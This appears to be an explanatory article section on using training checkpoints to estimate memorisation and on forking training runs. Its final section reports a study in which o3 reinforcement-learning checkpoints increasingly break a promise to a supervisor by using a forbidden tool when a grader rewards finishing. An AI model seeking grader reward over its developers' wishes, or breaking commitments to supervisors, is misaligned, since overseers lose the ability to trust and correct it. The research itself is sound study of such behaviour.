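Researchers can use checkpoints alone to separate the effect of training on a particular passage from the effects of the rest of training. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* estimates how much training on a passage improves a model's predictions of it. The paper uses difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one.

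Let Y be the average log-probability a model gives to a group of texts. The treated group is text the model trains on between two checkpoints, and the untreated group is text it never trains on:

Effect = [Y(treated, after) − Y(treated, before)] − [Y(untreated, after) − Y(untreated, before)]

Here is a made-up example, with log-probabilities per token:

| | Step 10,000 | Step 11,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
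| Text used in training between these steps | −3.00 | −2.85 | +0.15 |
| Text never used in training | −3.10 | −3.02 | +0.08 |

The estimated effect is 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07, which makes each token about 7% more probable. The treated text's improvement of 0.15 overstates the effect because the model was improving on all text at the time. The gap of 0.17 at step 11,000 also overstates it, because the treated text was already easier by 0.10 before the model trained on it.

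The method assumes parallel trends. In the example, this means that without training on the treated text, the model's predictions of it would also have improved by 0.08. The assumption is reasonable when developers shuffle their data, since the two groups then differ only by chance. It would fail if the treated text were mostly code and the model were improving faster on code than on other text. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that training, but a team can check whether predictions of the two groups improved in parallel over earlier checkpoints.

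The method also assumes that a text has no effect on the model before the model trains on it. Near-copies earlier in the corpus would violate this assumption. The researchers reduced this risk by using the deduplicated Pythia models and stopping at step 95,000, before the second pass through the data. They scored about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in training.

Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorisation. Much of what the models memorised had faded by the end of the first pass, and they memorised the most recent text most strongly. This agrees with Hubble's timing experiment but not with the earlier Pythia result that order hardly matters. Training on a passage had a larger immediate effect when the learning rate was higher. The researchers attribute the pattern partly to the learning rate,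 but the learning rate fell as training went on, so these checkpoints can't separate its effect from the effect of training stage.

Y could instead be an internal measurement, such as how strongly a neuron responds to each passage. But the method finds only effects specific to the treated text. If training on French novels improves a model's representation of all French text, treated and untreated, that improvement cancels out.

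### Forking a run

Researchers can isolate broader effects by forking a run. They load a checkpoint, continue training two or more copies of it, and change one thing in one branch. For example, they could lower the learning rate in one branch and keep it high in the other, while using the same data in both. Nothing that happened before the fork can explain a difference between the branches, as in the pronoun experiment on Pythia.

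*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for forks that change the data. Researchers choose test questions that show the behaviour of interest, such as "What is the capital of France?", and find documents in the next stretch of training that might contribute to it. They edit those documents, for example so that "Paris" and "France" no longer occur together, then retrain from the checkpoint. They must restore the optimizer state as well as the weights, or the branch will differ from the original run for reasons other than the edits. In the paper's case studies, the results supported a link between which words occur together and which facts a model learns, but the documents the researchers found didn't fully account for the model's abilities.

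A very small change at the fork can still have a large effect on the weights. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models, four versions for each of eight seeds. The four versions of each seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. The researchers then replaced one of the 256 sequences in a single batch for three of the versions, using a passage about a real person in one, a matched passage about an invented person in another, and random characters in the third. They left the fourth version unchanged.

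Fifty steps later, in all eight seeds, models gave the tokens of the prose passage they had trained on about 4% more probability than models trained on the other passage did. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference. Researchers with only the final checkpoints might have concluded that the models never learned the passages.

But the weights didn't return to where they would have been. At the end, the distance between altered models and their unaltered siblings was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. Yet CKA detected no difference between the conditions in any layer, and prediction error on new text was practically the same. A large distance between two branches' weights therefore doesn't show that the treatment did anything important. A good control is a third branch with an irrelevant change of similar size.

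The result of a fork may also depend on when it happens. Barez and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which degraded data caused permanent deficits when it was used early in training, but not when it was used later. Forks from a single run also share whatever was unusual about that run, so a team that wants to make a claim about training in general needs to fork several runs, as Speck and Shepard did.

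For example, researchers could test whether name mover heads produce the skill that appears after them by forking several training runs just before these heads form. In one branch of each run, they would suppress any head that starts copying names, and in another they would suppress the same number of unrelated heads. If only the first branch were slow to learn the task, that would be much stronger evidence that the circuit produces the skill than timing alone.

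### Stages of one reinforcement-learning run

Checkpoints from reinforcement learning raise the same problems, and few are public. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, had access to four from a single run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model increasingly did what it expected to earn reward from its grader, the program that scores its answers. This is hard to observe directly, because a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that follows its developers' wishes whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

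The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents in which a grader and OpenAI's leadership want different things. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and the leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish.

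At an early checkpoint, the copy trained to expect a grader that rewards finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

To address the possibility that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better, Højmark and colleagues ran a larger experiment on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. With three style choices and both directions for each pair, this took 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader grew in all three pairs that included it, while preferences in the other three pairs changed comparatively little.

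The pairs without a grader work much like the untreated text in difference-in-differences. If the later checkpoints were just more responsive to documents about any authority, those pairs should have changed too. The result is therefore better evidence than comparing early and late behaviour alone, although the increase was small and inconsistent on two of the four main tests. It still comes from one run, and no fork continued training with a different kind of reward.

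The evidence is also entirely behavioural. The experiment shows that the later checkpoints' choices depend more on what the documents say about the grader, but not what changed inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite some internal evidence from another model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's system card, probes showed that it represents tasks that are easy to cheat on differently from other tasks, and that this difference grew during training. Steering against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. Applying the same probes and steering to the o3 checkpoints would show whether a similar representation grew alongside the preference for the grader. Forking the run and training the branches with different rewards could test what made it grow.
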